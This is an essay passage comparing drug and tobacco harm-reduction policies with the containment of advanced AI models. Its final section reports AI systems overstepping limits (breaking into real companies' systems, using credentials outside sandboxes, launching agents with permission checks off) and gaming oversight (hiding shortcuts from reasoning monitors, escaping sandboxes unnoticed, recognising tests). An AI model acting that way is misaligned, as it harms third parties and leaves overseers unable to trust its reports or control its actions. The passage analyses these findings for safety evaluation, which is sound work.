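Researchers who had studied a similar programme in London, Ontario, doubted that its clients were sharing their drugs widely. In *RE: Safer Opioid Supply Programs Have Unintended Consequences*, they point out that clients became healthier and went to hospital less often with infections, which would be surprising if they were giving up most of their medicine. This is reasonable evidence that those clients weren't selling their drugs on a large scale, but a patient could sell a few tablets a day and still get healthier.

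In February 2025 British Columbia announced that patients would have to take their doses in front of a pharmacist or other health professional, and the rule took full effect on 30 December. The ministry allowed exceptions for stable patients in remote places and for people whose jobs or classes ruled out daily visits. As with take-home methadone, the province had to weigh the risk to outsiders against the burden on patients. The burden is heavier here because hydromorphone wears off much sooner than methadone, so a patient who depends on it may need several visits a day.

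Enrolment fell from a peak of about 5,000 to between 3,000 and 3,500 by late 2025, and much of the decline came before the deadline. Claire Rattée, then a Conservative opposition politician, took this as a sign that many people had been in the programme to sell their drugs. Jess Wilder, an addictions physician in Nanaimo, described patients becoming unstable without their medicine and pharmacies too short of staff to supervise them. Either explanation could account for the fall, because people who sell their tablets and people who can't get to the pharmacy would both drop out. To learn which explanation is right, the province would have to follow the people who left and see how many overdosed.

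The province may not run the new system long enough to learn much from it. On 24 November 2026 the new Conservative premier, Lorne Doerkson, told three ministers to end safer supply and review overdose prevention sites. *Doerkson's Mandate Letters Aim to Reverse NDP's Actions* (MacLeod, 2026) reports that the letters are meant to undo much of the previous government's work. Advocates expect more deaths, according to *Doctors, advocates fear end of safer supply under new B.C. Conservative government* (Joveski, 2026). Most of the evidence that both sides cite comes from the years when patients could take tablets home. Witnessed doses should prevent most diversion, so the studies that found harm to the province may no longer apply. But the patients who remain may also differ from those in the *BMJ* study, so its findings may not apply either.

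Recent death figures don't settle the argument either. British Columbia recorded 1,015 drug deaths from January to August 2026, 41 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2023, according to The Canadian Press' *July and August drug deaths in B.C. fall to lowest levels* (2026). An opponent could point out that deaths fell as the programme shrank. But The Canadian Press' *B.C. drug deaths rebound from May to June* (2026) describes the decline as in line with the rest of the continent, and paramedics attended a record 5,129 overdoses in May, the month with the fewest deaths in six years.

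### Decriminalisation and its reversal

British Columbia's decriminalisation trial began on 31 January 2023 under a three-year exemption from federal law. Adults could carry up to 2.5 grams in total of opioids, cocaine, methamphetamine or MDMA without being prosecuted. The government hoped that people who no longer feared arrest would be more willing to seek treatment. Possession offences fell to about a fifth of their 2019 level. But residents complained about drug use in public places, and in May 2024 the federal government approved the province's request to make it illegal again.

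In January 2026 the health minister, Josie Osborne, announced that British Columbia would let the exemption lapse because the trial "hasn't delivered the results" the province had hoped for. WTOP's *British Columbia ending its 3-year drug decriminalization pilot project* (2026) quotes her but gives no figure that would have counted as success. Radio NL reported that she also said it was difficult to attribute the record deaths of 2023 to any single factor. Her caution about the deaths was justified. In the 2025 paper, admissions rose by a further 1.27 per 100,000 a quarter after decriminalisation, but the result was barely significant. It lost significance when the researchers left out two comparison provinces that had run small safer-supply programmes.

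Oregon decriminalised drug possession before British Columbia did. Its voters passed Measure 110 in November 2020, and from the following February a fine replaced criminal penalties for possessing small amounts. Overdose deaths rose steeply, and in 2024 the state made possession a crime again.

Nguyen and colleagues summarise the competing studies of those deaths. Spencer compared Oregon with a weighted blend of other states and estimated that the measure had increased unintentional overdose deaths by 23 per cent. Joshi and colleagues used a similar method with more detailed data and found no change in Oregon or in Washington state, which had also loosened its law. In *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon*, Zoorob, Park and colleagues (2024) followed deaths for two years and accounted for when fentanyl had spread through each state's drug market. They found no link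 between the measure and fatal overdoses.

Fentanyl reached the western United States years after it reached the east. *It wasn't here, and now it is. It's everywhere*, a study of Oregon's drug supply, cites a 94 per cent rise in western deaths involving illicit fentanyl between July 2019 and December 2020, the largest rise of any region. Suppose deaths rise by 40 per cent in the year fentanyl takes over a state's drug market and then level off. If that year was 2017 in the comparison states and 2021 in Oregon, deaths in 2021 would rise by 40 per cent in Oregon and stay flat elsewhere. A researcher who ignored fentanyl would attribute the whole increase to Measure 110, even if the measure had no effect.

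Adjusting for fentanyl could understate decriminalisation's effect on deaths if decriminalisation helped the drug to spread. Any such effect was probably small, since fentanyl was already spreading across the region before the measure took effect. Zoorob and colleagues therefore have the better case, though no method can completely separate the effects of a law and a new drug that arrive in one state at almost the same time. The evidence does not show that Measure 110 caused many deaths, and it gives little reason to think that it prevented many.

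Voters and officials were also judging more than deaths. Overdose studies do not measure the complaint of someone who finds people smoking fentanyl at a bus stop. British Columbia banned public drug use again without waiting for evidence on deaths, and it did not need that evidence to conclude that public drug use was harming other people.

### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

The federal government made evaluation a condition of opening Insite. Safer supply, by contrast, began as an emergency measure, and at first the province's pharmacy database had no separate code for its prescriptions. Slaunwhite and colleagues had to infer from other details which prescriptions belonged to the programme, and they had no data on where the tablets went after they were dispensed.

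A ministry starting such a programme today could mark its tablets, much as New Haven numbered its syringes, and look for them in police seizures and among people who overdose without a prescription. It could also announce beforehand how it would respond to the results. For example, it might require witnessed doses if marked tablets turned up in more than 2 per cent of those overdoses, and close the programme if the share had not fallen a year later. The available data must be able to show whether the threshold has been crossed. A promise to stop if deaths rose across the province would have been of little use in British Columbia, because the estimate could not distinguish a large rise from a large fall.

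A company that keeps an AI model under containment needs a similar plan. Its logs cover only its own systems, but an AI containment failure in July 2026 harmed an outside company, so outsiders need a way to report damage. The developer should also say before release how much damage would make it withdraw the model, because that decision will be harder once customers depend on it.

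## Low-tar cigarettes and e-cigarettes: harm reduction sold by the producer

Health departments, charities and volunteers ran most of the drug programmes described so far, and they made no money from heroin. But from the 1950s onward, the companies that sold cigarettes also sold the versions that smokers believed were safer, and supplied much of the evidence about both. AI developers are in a similar position, since the company that sells a model usually also builds and tests its safeguards.

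In the 1950s researchers linked smoking to lung cancer and found that painting tobacco tar on mice could give them tumours. Many smokers quit, but most could not or would not. Health officials reasoned that people who kept smoking would be better off with less tar, which was a form of harm reduction, though not by that name. In 1966 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices American advertising, told manufacturers they could state a cigarette's tar and nicotine yields if they measured them with a standard smoking machine. According to the Federal Register (2008), the machine took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff every minute. The FTC wanted a common measure so that smokers could compare brands, and never meant the machine to imitate a person.

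The policy succeeded by that measure. The National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 13* (2001) reports that machine-measured tar in American cigarettes fell by more than 60 per cent over about fifty years, but it found no sign that public health had benefited.

### How a cigarette could do well on the machine

Manufacturers lowered the readings in several ways, including adding filters and using more porous paper. One of the most important was cutting tiny ventilation holes in the paper around the filter. When the machine drew on the cigarette, air came in through the holes and diluted the smoke. Smokers often covered the holes with their lips or fingers, and they could also take larger and faster puffs.

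If air from the holes makes up 60 per cent of a puff, the machine's 35-millilitre puff contains 14 millilitres of smoke. A smoker who covers the holes and takes a 56-millilitre puff gets four times as much smoke from the same cigarette. David Burns, who worked on the review, told CancerNetwork that this was "the perfect cigarette" from the industry's perspective.

Smokers did this because they were addicted to nicotine and adjusted their puffing until they got enough. Researchers call this compensation. A smoker's daily intake of tar is roughly

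tar = *n* × *r*

where *n* is the nicotine the smoker takes in each day and *r* is the amount of tar that comes with each milligram of nicotine. Ventilation holes dilute tar and nicotine together, so they leave *r* about the same, and addiction keeps *n* about the same. Someone who wants 20 milligrams of nicotine a day, from smoke with 12 milligrams of tar per milligram of nicotine, will inhale about 240 milligrams of tar whatever the packet says. The review found that people who chose to switch to lower-yield brands appeared to compensate completely.

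This differs from risk compensation, because smokers inhaled more deeply for the nicotine, not because they felt safer. But feeling safer also did harm, because many smokers switched to "light" brands when quitting would have lowered their risk.

The tar reading failed as a proxy measure because the designers knew how the machine puffed and could build a cigarette to suit it. An AI model that recognises tests could create a similar gap between test results and ordinary use, even if no designer intended it.

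### Studies that seemed to show a benefit

Besides machine readings, officials could cite several studies in the 1960s and 1970s that found less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered or low-tar cigarettes, a result researchers repeated in different populations. If the benefit was real, lung cancer deaths should have fallen as these brands took over the market. But deaths kept rising among white men until 1990 and were still rising among women when the review appeared. The American Cancer Society had also run two large studies more than twenty years apart. People in the second study smoked cigarettes with much lower tar readings but had a higher risk of lung cancer, even after researchers adjusted for how much and how long they had smoked.

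The National Cancer Institute suggested two reasons for the conflict. First, people who choose low-tar brands tend to worry about their health, so more of them may quit during a study that records smoking only at the start. Second, some studies adjust for the number of cigarettes smoked. Suppose a woman switches from 20 regular cigarettes a day to 26 low-tar ones and inhales the same total amount of smoke as before. Researchers who adjust for daily cigarettes will compare her with someone who smokes 26 regular cigarettes and inhales 30 per cent more, so the low-tar brand will look safer than it is.

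The review left the burden of proof with whoever claimed that low-tar cigarettes had a benefit. Officials had already recommended the cigarettes, but the review rejected this as a reason to keep doing so until researchers proved them useless. It called for measurements of both the dose people received and its biological effects.

That is a stricter standard than the National Research Council's panel applied to syringe exchange, and I think the difference is justified.

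A smoker who believes a false claim about low-tar cigarettes may give up a plan to quit, while a person who cannot get a sterile syringe will probably inject with a used one. The syringe exchanges also had no product to sell, unlike the tobacco companies.

### What the manufacturers knew

In 1999 the US government sued nine cigarette manufacturers and two trade organisations under an anti-racketeering law. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public, including about low-tar cigarettes. In *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the ruling. Its opinion describes internal documents showing that by the early 1970s the companies knew low-tar cigarettes were unlikely to be healthier. For some time they understood how smokers compensate for reduced nicotine "better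 than the public health community or government regulators". A 1975 company memo compared Marlboro with Marlboro Lights, and tests on smokers found that light and regular cigarettes delivered the same amounts of tar and nicotine.

The companies also hid their links to research they paid for. *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a Department of Justice brief to the Supreme Court, summarises Kessler's finding that company lawyers directed some research programmes and chose work likely to produce favourable results. Kessler also found that the Center for Indoor Air Research published influential papers on secondhand smoke without disclosing its links to the industry. The department was a party to the case, but the companies' lawyer told the appeals court that they were not challenging any of the findings of fact.

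It is less clear whether the companies also held back a safer cigarette. In 1953 they agreed not to advertise their own brands as less risky than the others. They also denied for decades that smoking caused disease, so they could not sell a cigarette as safer without admitting that the rest were dangerous. The National Cancer Institute's review describes internal documents about filters that removed particular toxins and treatments that reduced carcinogens, none of which became a product with proven benefits. But Kessler found that the government had not proved that the companies deliberately kept workable, less hazardous designs off the market.

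The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* banned terms such as "light" and "low tar" and required the companies to publish internal documents and corrective statements. It also barred them from reviving their joint research bodies. Appeals delayed the corrective newspaper and television advertisements until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

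The FTC withdrew its support for the machine test in November 2008, 14 years after it first asked the National Cancer Institute to look into the problem. Of the 36 comments on the proposal, 27 supported it and seven opposed it, and the opponents included all four major American manufacturers. The manufacturers wanted to keep the test until there was a better one, and one of them warned that companies would otherwise advertise figures from incompatible methods. This concern was reasonable, but a common test is of little use if its results are misleading for every brand. The manufacturers had also argued in court that the FTC had approved labels such as "light", although its 1966 guidance covered only plain statements of the readings. A later law requires companies to get an order from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before using such labels.

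### Nicotine without smoke

An e-cigarette, or vape, heats a liquid that usually contains nicotine and flavourings until it forms a vapour. Most of the toxins in cigarette smoke, including tar and carbon monoxide, come from burning tobacco. An e-cigarette burns nothing, so it cuts *r* in the formula above almost to zero. A user who puffs harder to get more nicotine still takes in little tar, so compensation does not cancel the benefit as it did with low-tar cigarettes.

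Vapour can still contain formaldehyde from overheated liquid and metal from the heating coil, and nobody yet knows what decades of inhaling flavourings will do. But researchers have measured toxins in users' bodies as well as in machine tests, and found much lower levels in people who switched completely from smoking to vaping. People who vape but keep smoking benefit much less.

The best-known trial is *A Randomized Trial of E-Cigarettes versus Nicotine-Replacement Therapy* (Hajek, Phillips-Waller and Przulj, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2019). It randomly assigned 886 smokers at English stop-smoking services to either an e-cigarette starter pack or up to three months of nicotine replacement, such as patches and gum. Both groups were offered at least four weeks of counselling. After a year, 18.0 per cent of the e-cigarette group had stopped smoking, compared with 9.9 per cent of the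 nicotine-replacement group. The researchers checked who had stopped with a breath test for carbon monoxide and counted anyone who did not take the test as a smoker.

The participants knew which product they had, and three-quarters had already used nicotine replacement, while only about two-fifths had tried e-cigarettes. Some of the e-cigarettes' advantage may therefore have come from their novelty. The trial's funding was public or charitable, and the team bought the starter packs wholesale, at £19.40 each for the main model.

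Most of the successful quitters in the e-cigarette group had not given up nicotine:

| After one year | E-cigarettes (438 people) | Nicotine replacement (446 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Had stopped smoking | 79 | 44 |
| Of these, still used the assigned product | 63 (80%) | 4 (9%) |
| Of these, used the other group's product | 2 | 9 |

These figures imply that only 3 or 4 per cent of the e-cigarette group had stopped smoking and used neither product, compared with 7 or 8 per cent of the other group. E-cigarettes therefore did better if the goal was to stop people smoking, and worse if it was to end their nicotine use. Methadone's defenders and critics disagreed over the same choice of goal.

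Continued vaping might matter less if it keeps people from going back to cigarettes. In *Continuing use of e‐cigarettes after stopping smoking and relapse*, Hajek, Przulj and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the trial, looking at people who said they were not smoking at six months. By one year, 38 per cent of those in the e-cigarette group had relapsed, against 52 per cent in the nicotine-replacement group. No breath test confirmed the six-month reports. The comparison is also weaker than the original trial's because it covers only people who had quit, and different kinds of people may have quit with each product.

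### What the other trials add

Cochrane's *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking*, a review updated in August 2026, covers 80 studies of 29,861 smokers. It estimates that 8 to 10 of every 100 people who try to quit with nicotine e-cigarettes will stop smoking for at least six months, compared with 6 of every 100 who use nicotine replacement. Based on 11 studies of 4,114 people, Cochrane is confident that e-cigarettes work better than nicotine replacement. It is less sure about serious side effects, which were rare in the trials. Hajek is among the review's authors, but a cancer charity and American government agencies funded it.

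The advantage is modest, since at least 90 of every 100 people who try to quit smoking with e-cigarettes don't succeed. Darush Attar-Zadeh, a respiratory pharmacist, told The Pharmaceutical Journal (*Vapes more effective than other smoking cessation methods, Cochrane review finds*, 2026) that the results do not show that vaping is better than the best use of nicotine replacement, which combines a patch with a faster-acting product and counselling.

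It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from nicotine. In *The Effect of 12-Week e-Cigarette Use on Smoking Abstinence at 1 Year*, 23.6 per cent of people given nicotine e-cigarettes and counselling reported a year later that they had not smoked in the past week. The figure was 19.7 per cent for those given nicotine-free e-cigarettes and 9.9 per cent for those given counselling alone. Holding and puffing on something may therefore help, although the trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit from nicotine. Fewer than 4 per cent of any group had stayed off cigarettes throughout.

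Results outside trials have been weaker. *Role of e-cigarettes and pharmacotherapy during attempts to quit cigarette smoking* followed 2,443 American daily smokers who had tried to quit. About 10 per cent were off cigarettes for at least a year, whether they had used e-cigarettes, medicine or nothing. People who use an aid may be more dependent to begin with, which would hide a benefit. The data also come from 2013 to 2016, when many devices delivered less nicotine. But the trial participants also received counselling, which people who buy e-cigarettes in a shop do not.

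### Young people who never smoked

Low-tar cigarettes mainly harmed people who already smoked, but e-cigarettes can also attract people who would never have smoked. In the US government's National Youth Tobacco Survey, the share of high-school students who had vaped in the past month rose from 1.5 per cent in 2011 to 27.5 per cent in 2019, then fell to 7.8 per cent in 2024. In Britain, surveys by the charity Action on Smoking and Health found that vaping among 11- to 17-year-olds roughly doubled between 2021 and 2022, to about 7 per cent, and stayed near that level through 2024.

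Many studies have found that teenagers who vape are more likely to smoke later. Self-selection is a serious problem in these studies, as it was with Montreal's syringe exchange, because a teenager who is willing to try one product may be willing to try the other. Smoking among American high-school students also fell from 15.8 per cent in 2011 to 5.8 per cent in 2019, while vaping soared, which counts against a large effect of vaping on smoking. Smoking might have fallen faster without e-cigarettes, so a smaller effect remains possible. Teenagers who become dependent on nicotine are also harmed to some degree even if they never smoke.

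### Britain, the United States and Australia

These three countries have had access to much the same research but have adopted very different rules.

| Country | How adults can legally buy e-cigarettes | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | In ordinary shops, from age 18; some stop-smoking services give them away | Limit on nicotine strength; ban on disposable vapes since June 2025 |
| United States | In shops, from age 21, if the FDA has authorised the product | By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised only tobacco and menthol flavours |
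| Australia | In pharmacies only, since July 2024; since October 2024 adults can buy weaker products without a prescription, if state law allows | Only tobacco, mint and menthol flavours; plain packaging |

The break-even calculation from the naloxone debate also shows how the same evidence about vaping can lead to different policies. If vaping is 5 per cent as harmful as smoking, a country could accept 19 new vapers who would never have smoked for each smoker who switches. If vaping is 20 per cent as harmful, the country could accept only four. The break-even number also depends on how many new vapers go on to smoke. If vaping is 5 per cent as harmful but leads one new vaper in 20 to become a smoker, the number falls from 19 to about ten.

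Public Health England made the 5 per cent figure famous in 2015 by describing vaping as around 95 per cent less harmful than smoking. The number came largely from expert judgement, because no one had vaped long enough for researchers to measure its effect on cancer rates. A *Lancet* editorial criticised the agency for relying on a small panel, some of whose members had links to the e-cigarette industry. The figure may be roughly right, but it is a weak basis for a precise calculation.

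Britain has given most weight to smokers. In 2023 the government announced it would offer a million smokers in England free vaping starter kits. Australia has given more weight to young people who don't smoke, and treats e-cigarettes as a medicine for quitting rather than a consumer product. American law requires the FDA to consider how likely existing users are to stop and other people are to start. The agency refused more than a million applications for flavoured products, largely because their makers had not shown that the benefit to adults outweighed the appeal to teenagers.

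Each approach has drawbacks. Teenage vaping rose sharply under Britain's approach, and the ban on disposables was a response. The United States and Australia now have large illegal markets in the products their rules exclude. Cochrane's findings apply only to regulated e-cigarettes, and Jamie Hartmann-Boyce, who co-wrote the review, warned that unlicensed ones may contain harmful chemicals or unstable batteries. Strict rules may therefore protect some teenagers but leave others, and some smokers, with more dangerous products.

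### Whether to work with the industry

Supporters of working with the industry point out that companies can develop and distribute a product on a scale that health services rarely match. In the American study of quit attempts, 23.5 per cent of smokers had used e-cigarettes and 19.3 per cent had used only medicines, even though doctors recommended the medicines. A company also has little reason to invest in a safer product if it is not allowed to tell customers so. In an ASH survey published in July 2026, 54 per cent of British adults thought vaping was at least as harmful as smoking, a belief that gives smokers no health reason to switch.

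Opponents reply that the industry has made this argument before. Some of the companies that sold low-tar cigarettes now sell e-cigarettes too, and they can profit from a customer who vapes at work and smokes at home, but not from one who gives up nicotine. They can mislead the public without faking data by choosing which studies to pay for and which to publish. Critics make a related complaint about AI companies that advertise their commitment to safety.

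The opponents have the better case about evidence, although the supporters have the better case about products. Hajek's team tested a commercial device without funding from its maker, chose which outcome to measure, and measured it in people using the device in daily life. Regulators can fund such studies through a levy on companies, without letting the companies choose the researchers or control publication. Long-term harm would still be uncertain. It took decades of lung cancer deaths to show that low-tar cigarettes had failed, and no e-cigarette trial has run for nearly that long.

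## Claude Mythos 5.2 and the models kept inside companies

The American company Anthropic released its newest Claude model on 9 November 2026 under two names. Both versions use the same underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong filters against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser filters and is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. The filters are meant to stop people with bad intentions. They do much less to protect against a model that has bad goals of its own, so that risk needs a separate assessment.

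Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos 5.2 "low", although neither the company nor anyone else had verified the model's alignment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before their release, wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that "Alignment is not solved". Anthropic had to decide whether the model was safe enough to use without proof of alignment, and relied mostly on its own tests.

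### What "low" means

The rating concerns the chance that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe, not how often it misbehaves. A model that cheats on small programming tasks every day could still be rated "low" if it had no realistic way to do severe damage.

Anthropic's risk rating has risen over the past year. In April 2026 the company called the risk from an earlier model, Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June it also rated the risk from Mythos 5 "very low". It raised the rating to "low" in August, after several accidents in cybersecurity tests.

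In one of them, the UK institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's cybersecurity filters were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic also found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during exercises they had been told were simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the fourth happened in January but was discovered only in August because the first search had missed it.

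None of this was a catastrophe, so it did not prove the "very low" rating wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Mythos 5.1, attributes the change to greater uncertainty. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents at length, tentatively agrees that the risk from Mythos 5.2 is still low. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he calls such ratings "a function of vibes" because Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement call. That fairly describes the last step, so the reasoning that precedes it matters more than the rating itself.

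### Character, ability and safeguards

Anthropic publishes a full risk report every few months and assesses each new model by how it differs from the last one. Most of the argument for the November rating is therefore in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August. That argument combines claims about whether the model has bad goals, its ability to do harm unnoticed, and the safeguards around it.

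| What would prevent a catastrophe | Anthropic's judgement in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| The model lacks strong abilities to act covertly | Likely |
| Its known faults are not very harmful | Expected harm is low |
| It has no severe hidden misalignment that affects all its behaviour | Very likely |
| Any severe hidden misalignment that appears only in some situations does little damage | Expected harm is low |
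| Safeguards stop a model with known faults, or faults that appear only in some situations | Likely for use inside the company, somewhat likely for use outside it |
| Safeguards stop a model whose hidden misalignment affects all its behaviour | Somewhat likely |

The last row matters most for anyone who hopes that containment can replace proof of alignment. Anthropic has the least confidence in its safeguards against a model with thoroughly bad goals that nobody has noticed, which is the model they would be needed for most. The argument for that case relies mainly on the claims that such a model is unlikely to exist and unlikely to be capable of much in secret. *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls the claim about limited covert ability the most important and some of the others unsatisfying.

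Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that such a model is very unlikely to exist. Earlier Claude models have not turned out that way, experiments with deliberately adverse training offer some reassurance, the training methods seem unlikely to produce such goals, and tests of the finished models found no sign of them. Anthropic claims no more than "unlikely" from any single reason, and only "somewhat unlikely" from two of them. Four moderate reasons can make a strong case together if they are independent, but these are not fully independent, because much of what Anthropic knows about its earlier models also comes from tests, which those models may have recognised too. Redwood Research, a group that works on AI control, had already questioned Anthropic's confidence in its assessment of Mythos Preview. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic argued that its tests would probably have detected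 a coherently misaligned model.

The claim about covert ability is also getting harder to defend. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at completing hidden side tasks without being detected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. The UK institute then tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, by telling it to try to escape a simulated sandbox. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits which files, tools and networks a model can reach. A monitoring program watched the model's actions but not its reasoning.

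凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the results for the weakest sandbox. Mythos 5.2 refused to attempt an escape in 64 per cent of runs. When it did try, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45 per cent of the time, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It therefore got out unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. This suggests that monitoring still works fairly well against difficult escapes, but a company can no longer assume that the model lacks the skill for an easy one.

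### The sandbox test

A model may be able to leave a sandbox and still choose not to. Anthropic measured this separately by giving models ordinary work in a sandbox that it had deliberately weakened. Help Net Security (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
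|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) probably describes the same test. O'Rahilly and Kaviani gave Claude models routine tasks and put something outside the sandbox that would help to finish them. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier ones. If the test is the same, the 3.1 per cent covers only cases in which a model used what it found outside, and leaves out many more in which it merely looked.

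The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could easily be chance, since it would amount to 31 cases against 33 in 1,000 scenarios. The fall from 39 per cent is far too large to be chance. But the percentage does not predict how often the model would break out in ordinary work, where sandboxes are usually stronger and incentives to break out are rarer. It is better evidence of how the models compare when they have such an incentive, provided that they treat the test as real.

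O'Rahilly and Kaviani also found that simple measures could prevent most cases of the model reaching outside its sandbox. One measure they tried, a practical form of harm reduction, was describing the sandbox and its rules to the model.

### When a model suspects a test

The UK institute found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. The model did not necessarily believe it was being tested, and the figure does not show that it behaved better as a result. But an alignment evaluation is meant to show what a model does when it thinks the consequences are real, and in nearly all of these cases the model had at least some doubt that they were.

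If a test has 500 scenarios and the model suspects it is being tested in 96 per cent of them, only 20 show how it behaves without that suspicion. Even if it behaves perfectly in all 20, a statistician could say with 95 per cent confidence only that it misbehaves less than about 14 per cent of the time when it suspects nothing. Those 20 scenarios may also be unusual in other ways, or the model may have suspected a test without writing that down.

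Evaluation awareness also makes good behaviour weaker evidence of good goals. Suppose, for illustration, that engineers think there is a 10 per cent chance that training has produced hidden bad goals, and that their tests would expose such a model nine times in ten. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. But if the model recognises tests so well that they would expose it only three times in ten, finding nothing leaves the chance at about 7 per cent. Developers who don't know how often their tests would catch a misaligned model can't know how much a pass should reassure them. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, adds that evaluation awareness should get harder to detect as models become more capable, because they will probably also get better at concealing that they have recognised a test.

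Anthropic looked inside the model for awareness of being tested. An investigator using interpretability tools, which read some of what a model's internal numbers represent, reviewed the transcripts of its behavioural tests. Another system then scored how far the model treated the situation as a test and how far this affected a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that this happened in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. This measure is stricter than the one behind the institute's 96 per cent, because it counts only transcripts in which awareness affected what the model did. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates the effect, so readers cannot tell how far, or in which direction, to correct the other results.

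A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better to look good, or worse because it thinks nobody real is involved. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the exercise in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

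The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation. That seems right, because in the original incident the model's belief was false and the people were real. The belief explains the attack but doesn't make the model any safer to deploy. But the recommendation also means that tests are now better at showing that a model is unsafe than at showing that it is safe.

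According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better. The two explanations are better training and greater awareness of being tested. Both could be true, and lower scores on more tests of the same kind would not settle the disagreement.

Evidence from ordinary use is less affected by this problem, because a model doing an employee's real work has less reason to suspect a test. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found that the model sometimes worked around broken permission controls or started other agents with permission checks turned off. These and similar cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of the monitored outputs. In each case the model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.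 This is more reassuring than a test score, but real work seldom gives a model the chance to do something catastrophic, and the figure includes only the cases that the monitoring detected.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Monitors often depend on the text a model writes while it works through a problem, before it answers or acts. If a model writes that it will fake a result because nobody will check, a monitor can flag this before anyone uses the result. This works as long as the model needs to write its reasoning down and has no incentive to leave parts of it out.

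Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which engineers accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Training had rewarded the model for not writing about shortcuts, rather than for not taking them. Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement.

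The measure failed much as machine-tested cigarettes did, though nobody at Google intended this. Google cites it as an example of why it does not normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The drawback of that policy is that engineers have to leave some objectionable reasoning alone to keep seeing it.

Even without a penalty, models may need to write out less of their reasoning. The UK institute measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing out any working. The best earlier model managed problems that would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra managed ones that would take about 40. A model that can do this can probably also do some planning without writing it down. Recent models are also better at leaving out specified content when instructed to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands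 of words. The institute gave no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

When Mythos 5 wrote that its targets were simulated, it was open about its plan, but a monitor that accepted this bad excuse would have let the attack go ahead. Written reasoning is still worth reading, because a model that writes about doing harm gives its overseers a good reason to stop it. Harmless-looking reasoning is weaker evidence than it was a year ago, so a company that relies on it should also check what the model does, and should design its limits to hold if both checks miss something.

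### Keeping a model inside the company

A developer that doubts its evidence about a model's alignment can keep the model for its own staff. Anthropic did this with a model it calls Model 2. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that the company had no plan to release it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company describing it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5".

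By November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all, according to *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed that their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models, which is the strictest form of the abstinence standard. The sources were anonymous and their accounts don't show what most employees think, but their worry about control matches what the UK institute has measured.

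An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The August risk report supports this. In it, Anthropic judged that known faults, or faults that appear only in some situations, were more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's own use of its models than through customers' use. This is plausible, because employees can give a model much more access than customers can.

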